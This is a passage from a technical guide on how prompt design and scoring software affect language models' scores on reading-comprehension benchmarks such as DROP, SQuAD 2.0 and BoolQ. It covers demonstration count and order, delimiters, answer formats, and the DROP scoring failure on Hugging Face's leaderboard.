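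For a well-behaved reading test with a fixed random set of demonstrations, a standard deviation of 2 or 3 points is a reasonable guess. The easiest way to measure it is to run the test with three or more seeds and publish all the scores.

### How many demonstrations

GPT-3's results on reading tests are the best-known evidence that demonstrations help. The table gives Brown and colleagues' scores, as accuracy for RACE and F1 for the other tests. The scores in the last column come from prompts with as many demonstrations as fit, or with the number that did best on the development questions.

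| Test | No demonstrations | One | Several |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 59.5 | 65.4 | 69.8 |
| CoQA | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| QuAC | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| RACE (high school) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 |

Scores rose by 12.9 points on DROP, 10.3 on SQuAD 2.0, and 3.5 or less on the other tests. The first demonstration accounted for over 80% of the gain on DROP but only a little over half on SQuAD 2.0, perhaps because one SQuAD 2.0 example can show either how to answer or how to abstain, but not both.

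More demonstrations did not always help GPT-3. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. The prompts with demonstrations presented the task as filling in a blank, and Brown and colleagues suggest that the models needed several examples to pick up the pattern. This change of format raised the largest model's accuracy by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20.

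HELM tested limits of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations. Every model improved clearly from zero to one on every test except a news summarization task, sometimes starting from an accuracy of 0%. Using more than one did not consistently help across models and tests. The largest version of OPT, an open model from Meta, was the exception and improved with every increase on three of the tests, including open-book NaturalQuestions.

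With instruction-tuned models, even the first demonstration may do nothing. These are Anvari's results for the main part of the study, in percent, with the forms from the previous experiment and a second set of shop receipts:

| Demonstrations | Llama 3 8B, forms (value F1) | Qwen2.5-7B, forms (value F1) | Qwen2.5-7B, receipts (value F1) | Qwen2.5-7B, receipts (exact match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
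| 0 | 35.9 | 55.2 | 89.3 | 68.7 |
| 1 | 55.7 | 54.3 | 88.9 | 73.7 |
| 2 | 58.7 | 54.1 | 90.5 | 76.2 |
| 3 | 58.1 | 56.0 | 90.4 | 76.8 |

On the forms, one demonstration raised Llama's score by almost 20 points and slightly lowered Qwen's. Qwen led Llama by 19 points without demonstrations but trailed it by 2 with three. Given the spread between sets, Qwen's small changes mean little, but Llama's gain is far too large to be due to chance.

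Cheng and colleagues make the strongest case against demonstrations for capable models. They tested instruction-tuned models, most of them released in 2024, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Demonstrations seemed to help on GSM8K at first, but the test software was scoring the last number in the model's output, which was not always the boxed answer that the prompt required. Once the researchers changed the software to read the box, the zero-shot prompt beat all the others except a few configurations with four to eight demonstrations, which scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference within the noise.

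Older and weaker models (Llama 2 7B, the first Qwen 7B and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2) still did better with demonstrations, even under the corrected scoring. In an unfinished study of shot counts, Somani (2024) similarly recommends zero demonstrations, or two at most, for large models and more for small ones.

These were math problems, and only part of the result carries over to reading. Once a model finds the correct number for a math problem, it needs to know only where to write it. In a reading test, a model that understands the passage can still lose points on conventions that the question does not reveal, such as how much of a phrase to include, whether to give the unit, and when to abstain. Demonstrations can therefore help a strong model on DROP or SQuAD 2.0 after they have stopped helping it on GSM8K, particularly under exact match. Qwen's results on the receipts fit this,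 since three demonstrations raised exact match by 8.1 points and value F1 by only 1.1. The model was already finding nearly the right text, and the examples moved it closer to the exact form that the scorer required.

People seem to choose the number of examples more from habit than from results like these. Lambert gives three to eight or more as the usual range for base models, with five for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and eight for GSM8K. The testing package DeepEval runs Dua and colleagues' test with five examples and allows no more, while Inspect Evals and EvalScope use three.

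A prompt can also contain fewer demonstrations than the stated number. HELM's researchers include fewer than five when five do not fit into the model's input, so a "5-shot" score on a test with long passages may come from prompts with only one or two. A worse problem occurs when the software cuts the test item to make room. One of Anvari's sets of three complex forms was so long that the software truncated the test document in all 47 of Qwen's prompts, and Anvari had to leave the result out. A tester who had not checked for truncation would have concluded that complex examples confuse the model.

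### The order of the demonstrations

Three demonstrations have six possible orders, and five have 120. A tester who uses a fixed set of demonstrations usually fixes their order too, without much thought.

In 2021, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, put the same few examples into different orders and found that, with the models of the time, accuracy on text classification could go from near guessing to near the best known results. The same year, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, in *Calibrate Before Use*, traced part of the problem to a recency bias, in which GPT-3 tended to repeat the answers closest to the end of the prompt. HELM's researchers cite their work for a case in which one model's accuracy on one test ranged from 30% to 80% depending on the details of the few-shot prompt.

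Both groups worked mainly with classification, where the same few labels apply to every question. Among the reading tests, BoolQ is the most exposed to order effects because its answers are all "yes" or "no". Since 62% of them are "yes", a model that ignored the passage and copied the answer of the last demonstration would score 62% if that answer was "yes" and 38% if it was "no". Swapping two examples could therefore change its score by 24 points. Real models are nowhere near this bad, but a weaker bias toward the last answer could still produce different scores for two models that read equally well. Balancing the answers in the demonstrations does not remove this bias, because one answer still has to come last.

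A model's bias toward recent answers is less of a concern in tests with span answers, because the answer to a question about one topic is almost never a plausible answer to a question about another. Abstention is the exception. "Unanswerable" is a plausible answer to any question in SQuAD 2.0, as "no answer" is in QuAC, so a prompt whose last two demonstrations both have that answer might push a model toward abstaining too often.

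Direct evidence on order from newer models is scarce. Anvari never reordered the same set, so the 8-point gaps between sets include any effect of order, as do the differences between HELM's redraws. The closest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who replaced half of the words in each example with "XXX", or scrambled all of the words, and ran three sizes of Qwen2.5 on the two math tests. In most settings accuracy barely fell, and the 72-billion-parameter model sometimes did slightly better with half the words missing. If a model scores the same when its examples are partly unreadable, the order of intact examples can hardly affect its score much. This reasoning applies to strong models on math problems, but it is weak evidence about small models or base models, which depend more on their demonstrations, and no evidence about yes/no questions.

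Checking whether the order of demonstrations affects the score takes little compute. With three demonstrations, a tester can run all six orders on a few hundred training questions and see whether the scores differ by more than chance. The check is unnecessary if the tester draws new demonstrations for each question, because the order then varies too.

### Format or task

Demonstrations that raise a score may have taught the model how to do the task, or only what an answer should look like. If they taught only the format, the few-shot score measures the model's reading better than the zero-shot score, which also drops when the model guesses the format wrong. If they taught the task, the few-shot score measures reading plus the ability to learn from examples.

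The best-known evidence that demonstrations help mainly by showing the format comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with labels chosen at random from the same list, so that a positive film review might be labeled "negative". Accuracy barely dropped, though it should have collapsed if the models learned the task from the pairing of inputs and labels. The examples still showed what kind of text to expect and which labels were available, and this was apparently most of what the models learned from them.

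One objection is that their tests were classification and multiple-choice tasks. A model that can already recognize a positive review needs only the names of the labels, so it has little to learn from the pairing of inputs with labels. Another objection is that the result may depend on model size. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, reversed the labels instead of randomizing them. Large models tended to follow the reversed labels, while small ones kept to the usual meaning, so at least some models do learn from the pairing.

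The closest experiment to this one on extractive question answering is Zhang and colleagues' test on XQuAD, in which random answers lowered two base models' F1 scores by about 25 points. The random answers came from other examples, so most of them did not occur in the passages they were attached to. The demonstrations therefore gave wrong answers and also broke the format rule that an answer is a piece of the passage. The result does not show which of these caused the drop, so it does not refute the format view for reading. Random answers did not lower GPT-4's score once the prompt described the required form in words, which favors the format view for that model.

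A cleaner experiment would replace each gold answer with a wrong span from the same passage. For example, a demonstration would give "Houston" as the answer to the question of who scored the first touchdown. The answers would still have the right form, so any drop in the score would come from their content.

GPT-3's scores provide indirect evidence that demonstrations help most when there is more answer format to learn. Brown and colleagues scored RACE by likelihood, so GPT-3 didn't have to write its answers in a particular format. Demonstrations raised its score on the high-school questions by only 1.3 points, compared with more than 10 on SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, where it had to generate the answer text. Gains were also small on CoQA and QuAC, where the question history already shows the form of an answer. RACE's small gain may also reflect its long passages, since few of them fit into a GPT-3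 prompt. Even with demonstrations, GPT-3 scored 36.5 on DROP, compared with 89.1 for the best fine-tuned system at the time, so the demonstrations did not teach it to do DROP's arithmetic reliably.

Cheng and colleagues tested which parts of their demonstrations mattered, using the original scoring, which penalized answers in the wrong form. They replaced the example questions with "xxx", then the questions and the worked solutions, and finally everything, including the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each step. With only the closing phrase left, it was still above the zero-shot level, and it returned to that level when the phrase was replaced too. The phrase contains no mathematics, so this part of the gain must have come from format.

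However, demonstrations do not reliably teach models the answer format. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, told 20 instruction-tuned models to answer multiple-choice questions with only the label of the right option, and counted any other output as wrong. On MMLU, three demonstrations raised average accuracy by 3.1 points when the labels were letters and lowered it by 0.2 points when they were numbers, and neither change was statistically significant. Some models' scores changed much more, in both directions. With demonstrations, the accuracy of one Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose by 26.6 points from 29.1% when the labels were letters, and fell by 13.6 points from 65.4% when they were numbers.

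Some gains are hard to explain by format. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 words with a random punctuation mark or space inserted between the letters and asked for the original word. It got 8.3% right with no demonstrations, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with several. One example fully shows the format of such a task, yet further examples added another 22 points. On words spelled backwards, GPT-3 stayed below 1% however many examples it was given, so demonstrations could improve only an ability that the model partly had. The weaker models in Cheng and colleagues' study also kept their gains after the scoring fix removed the benefit of a tidier answer. Cheng and colleagues think the worked solutions supplied reasoning steps that these models could not produce on their own.

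In reading tests, demonstrations most likely help mainly by showing the model the dataset's conventions about answer length, units and when to decline to answer. Weaker models probably also learn something from them about how to find or compute an answer. A tester can separate the two effects by scoring the same outputs by exact match and by a more lenient measure. If demonstrations raise only the exact-match score, as was nearly the case for Qwen on the receipts, the model was already finding the answer without them.

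## How the prompt is laid out

Two prompts can contain the same examples in the same order and still be laid out differently. One may write "Question:" where the other writes "Q:", or separate the examples with a blank line instead of a row of hash marks. On some tests, changes this small have moved a model's accuracy by more than 20 points. There is less evidence for reading comprehension, where the layout choices that matter most are probably how the model is supposed to abstain and whether it answers multiple-choice questions with a letter.

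### Two templates for one question

A tester who writes a prompt template chooses the instruction, the labels, the delimiter and the style of the answers in the examples ("44", "44 yards" or a full sentence). For an instruction-tuned model, the tester must also fit the text into a chat format.

Here is the touchdown question from DROP in a bare template, with one demonstration. Both passages are cut to their first words.

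```
Passage: Marta planted six pear trees ...
Question: How many of the pear trees survived the storm?
Answer: 4

Passage: Oakland led early, when quarterback JaMarcus Russell ...
Question: Who scored the first touchdown of the game?
Answer:
```

The next template asks for the same thing. Its layout follows EvalScope's version of the test by Dua and colleagues, with the wording changed.

```
Read the passage and answer the question. An example comes first.

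# Example
---
Passage: Marta planted six pear trees ...
Question: How many of the pear trees survived the storm?
Answer: 4

# Your task
---
Passage: Oakland led early, when quarterback JaMarcus Russell ...
Question: Who scored the first touchdown of the game?

Reason step by step. Then finish with a line that begins "Answer:".
```

The bare template suits a base model, which might respond to the longer one by writing more instructions. The longer template suits an instruction-tuned model, which will probably write a few sentences and then the answer. However, the longer template is flawed because its demonstration gives only an answer, even though the model is instructed to reason. A model that copies the demonstration will skip the reasoning, which could lower its score on DROP's counting questions.

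Instruction-tuned models normally receive their input in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message starts and ends and where the model's reply begins. A tester can put all the demonstrations and the question into one user message, as EvalScope does, or present each demonstration as an earlier exchange, with its question as the user's message and its gold answer as the model's reply. With separate exchanges, the chat markers separate the demonstrations, so the tester doesn't have to choose a delimiter.

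### One character between the examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the delimiter. They tried 30 single characters: the newline and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. Their main models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and they put all demonstrations and the question into one user message. The main tests were MMLU (exam questions), ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), all multiple-choice. These are the MMLU results, in percent:

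| Model | Best delimiter | Worst delimiter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0 (newline) | 33.7 (&) | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0 (!) | 40.1 ($) | 25.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2 (!) | 30.8 (?) | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2 (!) | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.59 (@) | 32.97 (?) | 45.6 |

(The paper's summary gives Qwen a gap of 23.5 points, but its full list of scores has a lower one, for the dollar sign.)

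Most of GPT-4o's large gap comes from two delimiters, the question mark (32.97) and the colon (48.89). Its scores with the other 28 ranged from 61.0 to 78.59. The exclamation mark, which was best for three of the other models, was GPT-4o's third worst. GPT-4o's results are also the least comparable with the rest, because the researchers had no access to its probabilities. They had it write its answer and extracted the letter with a search pattern, which may have caused some of the drop.

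Su and colleagues write that changing the delimiter can put any model in the lead. Their full MMLU scores support this only if the models can use different delimiters. When the three small models share a delimiter, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 characters, Gemma leads with the other five, and Llama 3.1 8B never leads. A different leader with five of the 30 characters is still a large effect for a choice that most testers would not think to report.

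The larger Llama model was not clearly steadier than the smaller one. From the 8B to the 70B version, the gap fell from 18.3 to 16.1 points on MMLU and from 5.8 to 2.6 on ARC-Challenge, but rose from 29.1 to 40.0 on CommonsenseQA. Adding examples did not remove the problem either. The researchers varied the number of examples from two to ten and found large differences throughout. On Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' messages into categories, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy could be 20% or 80% depending on whether a space or a newline separated the examples.

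They then added an opening line stating that the examples are "separated by" the delimiter in use. This raised the average score over the 30 delimiters in all nine combinations of model and test. They left out Gemma because it has no system prompt. On MMLU, Qwen gained 14.2 points and the two Llama models just under 3 each. On CommonsenseQA, both Llama models gained more than 25 points, but for that test the new line also introduced the examples as multiple-choice questions with answers, which may account for part of the gain.

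Naming the delimiter raised the average score but did not consistently make scores less sensitive to the choice of character. According to the full score lists, it narrowed the gap between the best and worst characters in five of the nine combinations and widened it in four. For Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, the gap grew from 29 to 46 points because scores rose far more with some delimiters than with others.

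The researchers also fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on ordinary instruction data, and separately on the same data with random delimiters. They report that the random delimiters did not help, but the model was already barely sensitive to delimiters after the ordinary fine-tuning, with MMLU scores between 57.0 and 58.1 across all 30. Without scores from before the fine-tuning, it is impossible to tell whether the training made the model steady. Either way, not all instruction-tuned models show a gap of 20 points.

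To look for a mechanism, Su and colleagues used a dictionary lookup task, in which the prompt lists pairs of keys and values and the model must return the value for one key. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the delimiter. They measured how strongly each key influenced the output by removing parts of the input and recording how the output changed. With newlines instead of spaces between the pairs, the score for the correct key, relative to the other keys, was 25% higher, a difference far too consistent to be chance. They call these attention scores and conclude that a good delimiter directs the model's attention to the relevant part of the input. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why one character works better than another. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since newlines made up 67% of the delimiters they counted in one public set of instruction data,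 but that would not explain why the exclamation mark did so well.

### What this means for a reading test

None of these benchmarks tests reading comprehension, since the MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA questions come without a passage and the lookup task involves no prose. The delimiter probably matters less on DROP or SQuAD, for two reasons. Both templates above start every example with the label "Passage:", so a model can find the boundary even if the delimiter is odd. The characters tested also did not include the blank line (two newlines), which is the standard choice in *OLMES*.

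The experiment also seems to have disadvantaged the smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B reached 52.0% on MMLU with its best delimiter, while the base version of the same model scores 66.9% under the *OLMES* rules. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures are 60.2% and 70.6%. Su and colleagues say they wanted a consistent procedure rather than the best scores. Their configuration also removed the space between "Answer:" and the answer. A model that already does poorly with an unfamiliar layout may be more sensitive to an unusual delimiter.

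Unlike an MMLU prompt, a reading prompt includes passages that can contain line breaks, so a single newline, one of the two delimiters the researchers recommend, cannot reliably mark where an example ends. A blank line followed by a label is safer. When a tester has not used a model before, trying two or three ordinary delimiters on a few hundred training questions will show whether there is a problem.

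### Earlier evidence on labels and spacing

The delimiter is only one part of the template. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied nearly all of the template's formatting but kept its words the same. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats by changing capitalization, the punctuation after a label, the spacing between fields, and the numbering of options. They applied it to 19 multiple-choice and 34 classification tasks, keeping the demonstrations and their order fixed. They tested three sizes of Llama 2, Falcon 7B and its instruction-tuned version, and GPT-3.5.

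For each task, the researchers drew ten formats at random and recorded the spread, the difference between the best and worst accuracy. The median spread was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread for the Llama 2 models was always at least 15 points, and the largest spread, for Llama 2 13B, was 76 points. Using a larger model, more demonstrations or instruction tuning did not eliminate the spread. They found similar results on selected non-classification tasks.

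Some of the median spread is due to chance. If ten formats were equally good and a model answered 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, chance alone could separate the best and worst scores by up to about 4.5 points on average, but it cannot produce spreads of 15 points or more.

In one task, the model reads a short passage and decides which of four kinds of stereotype it concerns. Llama 2 7B got 4.3% right with the labels "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing would get 25%. This is an extreme case, but when Sclar and colleagues changed one element of a format at a time, 11% of the changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points.

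The effects were also hard to predict. No capitalization or spacing choice was reliably better across formats, and the punctuation after a label had a clear effect of its own on only about a fifth of the tasks. Two small changes in a row produced a steady rise or fall in the score no more often than three formats in random order would. A tester therefore cannot reliably improve a poor template in small steps, and it is better to sample many formats. With 320 formats per task, the median spread was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 for Llama 2 70B.

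Format effects differed between models, so a change of format could reverse their ranking. When one of Llama 2 13B and 70B led by at least 2 points on a task, changing the format put the other ahead by at least 2 points 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) examined whether a template that works well for one model also works well for another. They split a template into four parts: the wording around the input, the wording around the answer, the separator between the two, and the separator between examples. By combining the options for each part, they made 216 templates for classifying film reviews and 168 for each of three other datasets, which cover news topics, types of question and types of encyclopedia entry. They tested 21 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

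Even for the largest models, the standard deviation of accuracy could reach 35% of the mean, or 14 points for a model averaging 40%. This variation is across ten templates and three sets of examples, so it includes the effect of the examples as well as the layout.

One study tested whether the templates that work best for one model also work best for others. It ran 30 templates on each model and compared the ten best for each pair of models. Only a few pairs shared more than six of their ten best templates, while two lists drawn at random would share three or four. Even models from the same family, trained on the same kind of data, often had different best templates. Changing the examples in the prompt also changed which templates were best, so a template tuned with one set of examples may not suit another.

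The proposed remedy is to run each question through several templates and average the probabilities the model gives each label. With five templates, Llama 2 70B's accuracy on film reviews rose from an average of 83% to 95%, and its standard deviation fell from 14 points to 1. The method takes five times as much computation. It also needs a fixed list of answers, so in this form a tester could use it on BoolQ but not on DROP.

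A smaller check in *OLMES* found little effect from switching to one alternative layout that an ordinary tester might choose. The alternative replaced "A." with "A)", added a line break before the answer label, and changed "Answer" to "Correct answer". The scores of five base models on three multiple-choice tests moved by at most 1.8 points, within the margin of error. The check varied the wording much less than the other two studies did, and none of its tests involved a passage. Still, it suggests that the large differences in those studies reflect the worst of many formats, and that two sensible templates will often agree to within a couple of points. But a tester can't tell by looking whether a template is one of the bad ones for a given model, as the example with the colons shows.

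### How to say that there is no answer

SQuAD 2.0, by Rajpurkar and colleagues, lists no gold answer for unanswerable questions, so the tester has to invent a way for the model to abstain. Inspect Evals asks the model to return the word "unanswerable" and replaces the empty gold answer with that word, as the LM Evaluation Harness does.

In one passage from the test, the Norse leader Rollo swears fealty to King Charles III. The question asks who King Charles III swore fealty to. A model that replies "The passage doesn't say" is correct, but it scores 0 on both exact match and token F1 because none of its words match the expected answer, "unanswerable". The reply "This question is unanswerable" also scores 0 on exact match, but the usual formula gives it an F1 of 0.4 because one of its four words matches.

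About half of the scored questions are unanswerable, so a careful model can lose up to half of its score if the prompt never gives the required word. In a template without an instruction, the word can come only from the examples, and a small random set may include no unanswerable question. An instruction that gives the word removes that risk, but if it also invites the model to abstain when unsure, the model may abstain on questions it could have answered. A tester can check for this by reporting the scores on answerable and unanswerable questions separately, since a change of wording that only makes the model abstain more or less often will raise one score and lower the other.

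SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC both include questions that the passage doesn't answer, so the prompt writer must choose what the model should output for them. If one SQuAD 2.0 prompt asks for "unanswerable" and another asks for "no answer", their scores may differ only because the model is more likely to produce one of those phrases.

### Letters or full text

For BoolQ and RACE, the tester chooses whether to list the answer options in the prompt. In the letter form, a BoolQ prompt lists them as "A. yes" and "B. no", and the software compares the probabilities of "A" and "B". In the full-text form, the prompt leaves the options out, and the software compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

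*OLMES* reports both forms for 15 base models. The table shows scores for four of them on BoolQ and ARC-Challenge, in percent. *OLMES* does not include RACE, but ARC-Challenge, like RACE, has school questions with four longer options.

| Base model | BoolQ, letter | BoolQ, full text | ARC-Challenge, letter | ARC-Challenge, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 48.1 | 78.2 | 27.2 | 49.7 |
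| Llama 2 7B | 57.5 | 86.1 | 52.6 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 84.8 | 87.5 | 79.3 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.7 | 91.2 | 93.7 | 69.0 |

When it has to answer with a letter, Llama 2 7B scores lower on BoolQ than it would by always answering "yes", but it gets 86.1% with full-text answers. It could read the passages well enough but could not connect its answer to a letter. Falcon 7B scores 27.2% on ARC-Challenge, close to random guessing, for the same reason. Models learn to match answers to letters during training. One version of OLMo 7B was at chance on the letter form of MMLU until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its score on the full-text form was already improving.

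On tests with longer options, the order reverses for stronger models, which score lower when they have to answer in full text. Llama 3 70B loses almost 25 points on ARC-Challenge this way. The full-text format doesn't show the options side by side, so the model cannot compare them, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense. On BoolQ, showing the options adds nothing because every question has the same two, and full text was better for 13 of the 15 models.

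Another explanation for weak full-text scores is that the model spreads its probability over different wordings of the right answer. If the option is "whirlpool bath", the model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is not on the list. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when this can matter. Let $M$ be the total probability that the model gives to the listed options, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ the probabilities of the top two. Other wordings cannot change the model's choice if

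$$1 - M < P_1 - P_2$$

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.1 is less than the 0.2 gap between them, so "whirlpool bath" would still have the higher probability even if all of that 0.1 belonged to synonyms of "puddle".

Listing the options in the prompt raises $M$. When the prompt listed the options and included two demonstrations, other wordings could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' answers. But listing the options substantially lowered accuracy for two of the three base models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested, OPT 30B and the smaller GPT-3 model, curie. The models in their study are now old, and the *OLMES* results suggest that listing the options lowers accuracy mainly for weak base models.

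The difference between the letter and full-text forms may also explain why the delimiter mattered less on ARC-Challenge, where the gaps were at most 10.5 points, than on CommonsenseQA, where they reached 40. Su and colleagues probably scored ARC-Challenge by full text, since the software they used has traditionally done so and their average for Llama 3.1 70B, 68.7%, is close to the full-text score in the table and far from the letter score. The delimiter may therefore matter more when Llama has to produce a letter, which would be another advantage of the full-text form of BoolQ.

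*OLMES* requires running both forms for every model and every test and reporting the better score. This lets a weak base model answer in full text and a strong one answer in letters. A drawback is that two scores in the same column may come from different tasks, one with the options visible and one without. The rule also picks the form by its score on the test questions, which inflates the result slightly, by up to about 0.8 points on average for a model scoring 70% on the 1,000 questions that *OLMES* samples from BoolQ. That is small compared with the 28.6 points that Llama 2 7B would lose by having to answer in letters.

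Spacing also matters in the letter form, because many models treat an "A" at the start of a line and an "A" after a space as different tokens. The *OLMES* template puts a space before each option's letter so that the letter in the list is the same token as the one that should follow "Answer:".

A tester who uses a ready-made package may not notice which prompt format the package has chosen. According to its current documentation, the LM Evaluation Harness has a setting that automatically builds prompts with lettered options, and testers can switch a task to another format when starting a run. Two scores labeled "BoolQ, 5-shot" can therefore differ by almost 30 points for a model like Llama 2 7B, even with the same software and demonstrations.

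## How the answer is cut off and scored

On DROP, the model writes its answer instead of picking an option, so the testing package has to end the output, find the answer in it, normalize that answer and compare it with the gold answers. An error in any of these steps can give a correct answer a score of zero. In late 2023, such errors left most models on a well-known public ranking with DROP scores below 10 out of 100.

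### From the model's text to a score

In lm-evaluation-harness, the tester lists a task's stop sequences in a field called `until`. A line break works well with a bare prompt template, because a DROP answer fits on one line. If the template tells the model to reason first, a line break could end the output after the first line of reasoning, before any answer.

Extraction means finding the answer in the model's output. A base model's whole output may be the answer, but a model that reasons first needs a marker before its answer. In EvalScope's version of the test by Dua and colleagues, the marker is the word "Answer:", and software can keep what follows it. Suppose the model writes "Russell's pass to Schilens came first." then, on a new line, "Answer: Chaz Schilens". If extraction works, exact match and F1 are both 1. If the software looks for a different phrase, finds nothing and scores the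 whole reply, precision is 0.25, because only two of the reply's eight distinct words are in the gold answer. F1 is then 0.4 and exact match is 0.

Inspect, software from the UK AISI, includes several ready-made scoring rules, each of which can make mistakes. One accepts a reply if the gold answer appears anywhere in it, so it would accept "110" when the answer is 10. Another looks for the gold answer at the end of the reply by default, so it rejects "44 yards" when the answer is 44. A third extracts the answer with a search pattern that the tester writes. The tester can also have Inspect strip currency signs and thousands separators from numbers before comparing them.

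DROP's own scorer normalizes more heavily than SQuAD's. It splits the text at spaces and hyphens, deletes punctuation and articles, and converts every piece it can read as a number to a standard form, so "10" becomes "10.0". It then compares the reply and the gold answer as sets of words, so a repeated word counts once.

*tatqa_metric.py*, the scoring code of another question-answering test, adapts DROP's scorer and shows the details of this comparison. The rule that sets F1 to 0 when the numbers disagree does not apply if the two answers share even one number. If the gold answer is 10, a model that hedges with "10 or 12" gets 0.5, because one of its three words matches. "12" gets 0, and so does "ten", which the scorer does not recognize as a number.

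Correct answers can also score low when they are lists. The gold answer to one DROP question consists of three separate village names. The scorer pairs each predicted name with a gold name and averages the F1 over all three. If the software passes on "Kavadarci, Negotino and Vatasha" as a single string, the scorer pairs that string with one village, for an F1 of 0.4, and gives 0 for the other two. The average is 0.13 for a correct answer. About 6% of the DROP questions that Dua and colleagues examined have lists as answers, so this alone could lower the score of a model that answers every question correctly by around 5 points.

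### DROP on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. According to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the leaderboard was a wrapper around the LM Evaluation Harness. In late 2023 Hugging Face added three tests, including DROP. Its engineers expected models that did well on the existing tests to do well on DROP, but only a few did, and the great majority scored below 10 F1.

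Hugging Face's post *Open LLM Leaderboard* illustrates the problem with one example. The gold answer was 10. The model wrote "10", a blank line, and then "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". It had answered correctly, then followed the pattern of the examples in the prompt and started a new passage.

The normalizer split text at spaces but not at line breaks, so it treated "10", the blank line and "Passage:" as one piece. It deleted the colon but could not convert the rest to a number, so the 10 never became "10.0". A later step separated the words, but only after the number conversion. The gold answer had become "10.0" and the reply contained "10", so the scorer found no overlap.

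The post lists seven words from the reply that went into the comparison. The table shows what each repair would do to the score.

| Repair | Words compared with "10.0" | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10, passage, 2011.0, census, recorded, population, 1001360.0 | 0 |
| convert the number correctly | 10.0, passage, 2011.0, census, recorded, population, 1001360.0 | 0.25 |
| end the output at the line break | 10.0 | 1 |

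In the middle row, precision is 1/7 and recall is 1, so F1 is 2 × (1/7) / (8/7), or 0.25. (The list leaves out "of", which is also in the normalized reply. With it, F1 would be 0.22.) Repairing the normalizer recovers a quarter of the credit, because the reply still contains six words that are not part of the answer. A name followed by the same invented passage would have scored about 0.4 even with the faulty normalizer, so numbers, which make up most of DROP's answers, lost the most credit.

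The software used a full stop as its stop sequence, so when the answer was 12.25, it ended the output at the decimal point and scored "12". Researchers from Zeno, a project for analyzing model outputs, helped Hugging Face examine five models. Falcon-180B and Mistral-7B scored lower than expected, Yi-34B and Tigerbot-70B did well, and XGLM-7.5B fell in between. None of the five got a decimal answer right.

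Cutting answers off at the first full stop also penalized better models. A strong base model copied the demonstration format, gave its answer without a full stop and went on writing the next passage until the end of its first sentence. A weaker model that wrote "10." would have got full marks, since the software would have stopped it right after the number.

To test the diagnosis, Hugging Face cut the saved outputs at the first line break and scored them again. The new DROP scores agreed well with the models' averages on four other tests. This is good evidence that the stop sequence was the main fault, though agreement with other tests is only an indirect check on DROP, which also involves arithmetic. Rescoring could not restore the decimals, because generation had stopped before the rest of the number.

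Fixing the scores properly required running the models again. In 10% of cases the gold answer was a decimal and the model had written the correct beginning. Another 40% of the remaining outputs ended in a number that might have been cut short. Together these groups made up 46% of the examples, and after adding the normalization failures, Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun over 50%. Updating the leaderboard with the new tests had already taken eight years of GPU time, much of it on DROP. The company chose to remove DROP from the leaderboard rather than rerun it.

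According to Hugging Face, the harness followed the official DROP code very strictly. The normalizer probably caused little trouble in 2019, when the tested systems returned only a span or number with no line break after it. It became a problem when testers used it on models that continue text.

DROP scores on the leaderboard were also hard to reproduce. In the discussion thread *drop score unreproducable in local server*, a user reported an F1 of 0.206 when the software ran two prompts at a time and 0.146 when it ran eight. The leaderboard team replied that it always ran one prompt at a time, and that changing the number is known to change scores on tests where the model writes its answer. The user also found that the model sometimes returned nothing for a question where the leaderboard had recorded an answer. No one in the thread explained the six-point difference.

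Stop sequences caused problems again in version 0.4.0 of the harness, where a bug sometimes cut outputs off too early, according to the *Releases* notes from EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that maintains the package. A later version fixed the bug. Comparisons between old and new scores therefore need to account for the software version as well as the prompt.

DROP did not return to the leaderboard. Hugging Face switched to a new set of tests in 2024 and retired the leaderboard in 2025. EleutherAI's *lm-eval* lists the new set among its additions for July 2024. DROP remains in use. NVIDIA's *LM Harness Evaluation Type* includes it among the harness's reading-comprehension tasks, and the maintainers of Inspect Evals were still updating their version in February 2026.

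### Right answers in the wrong form

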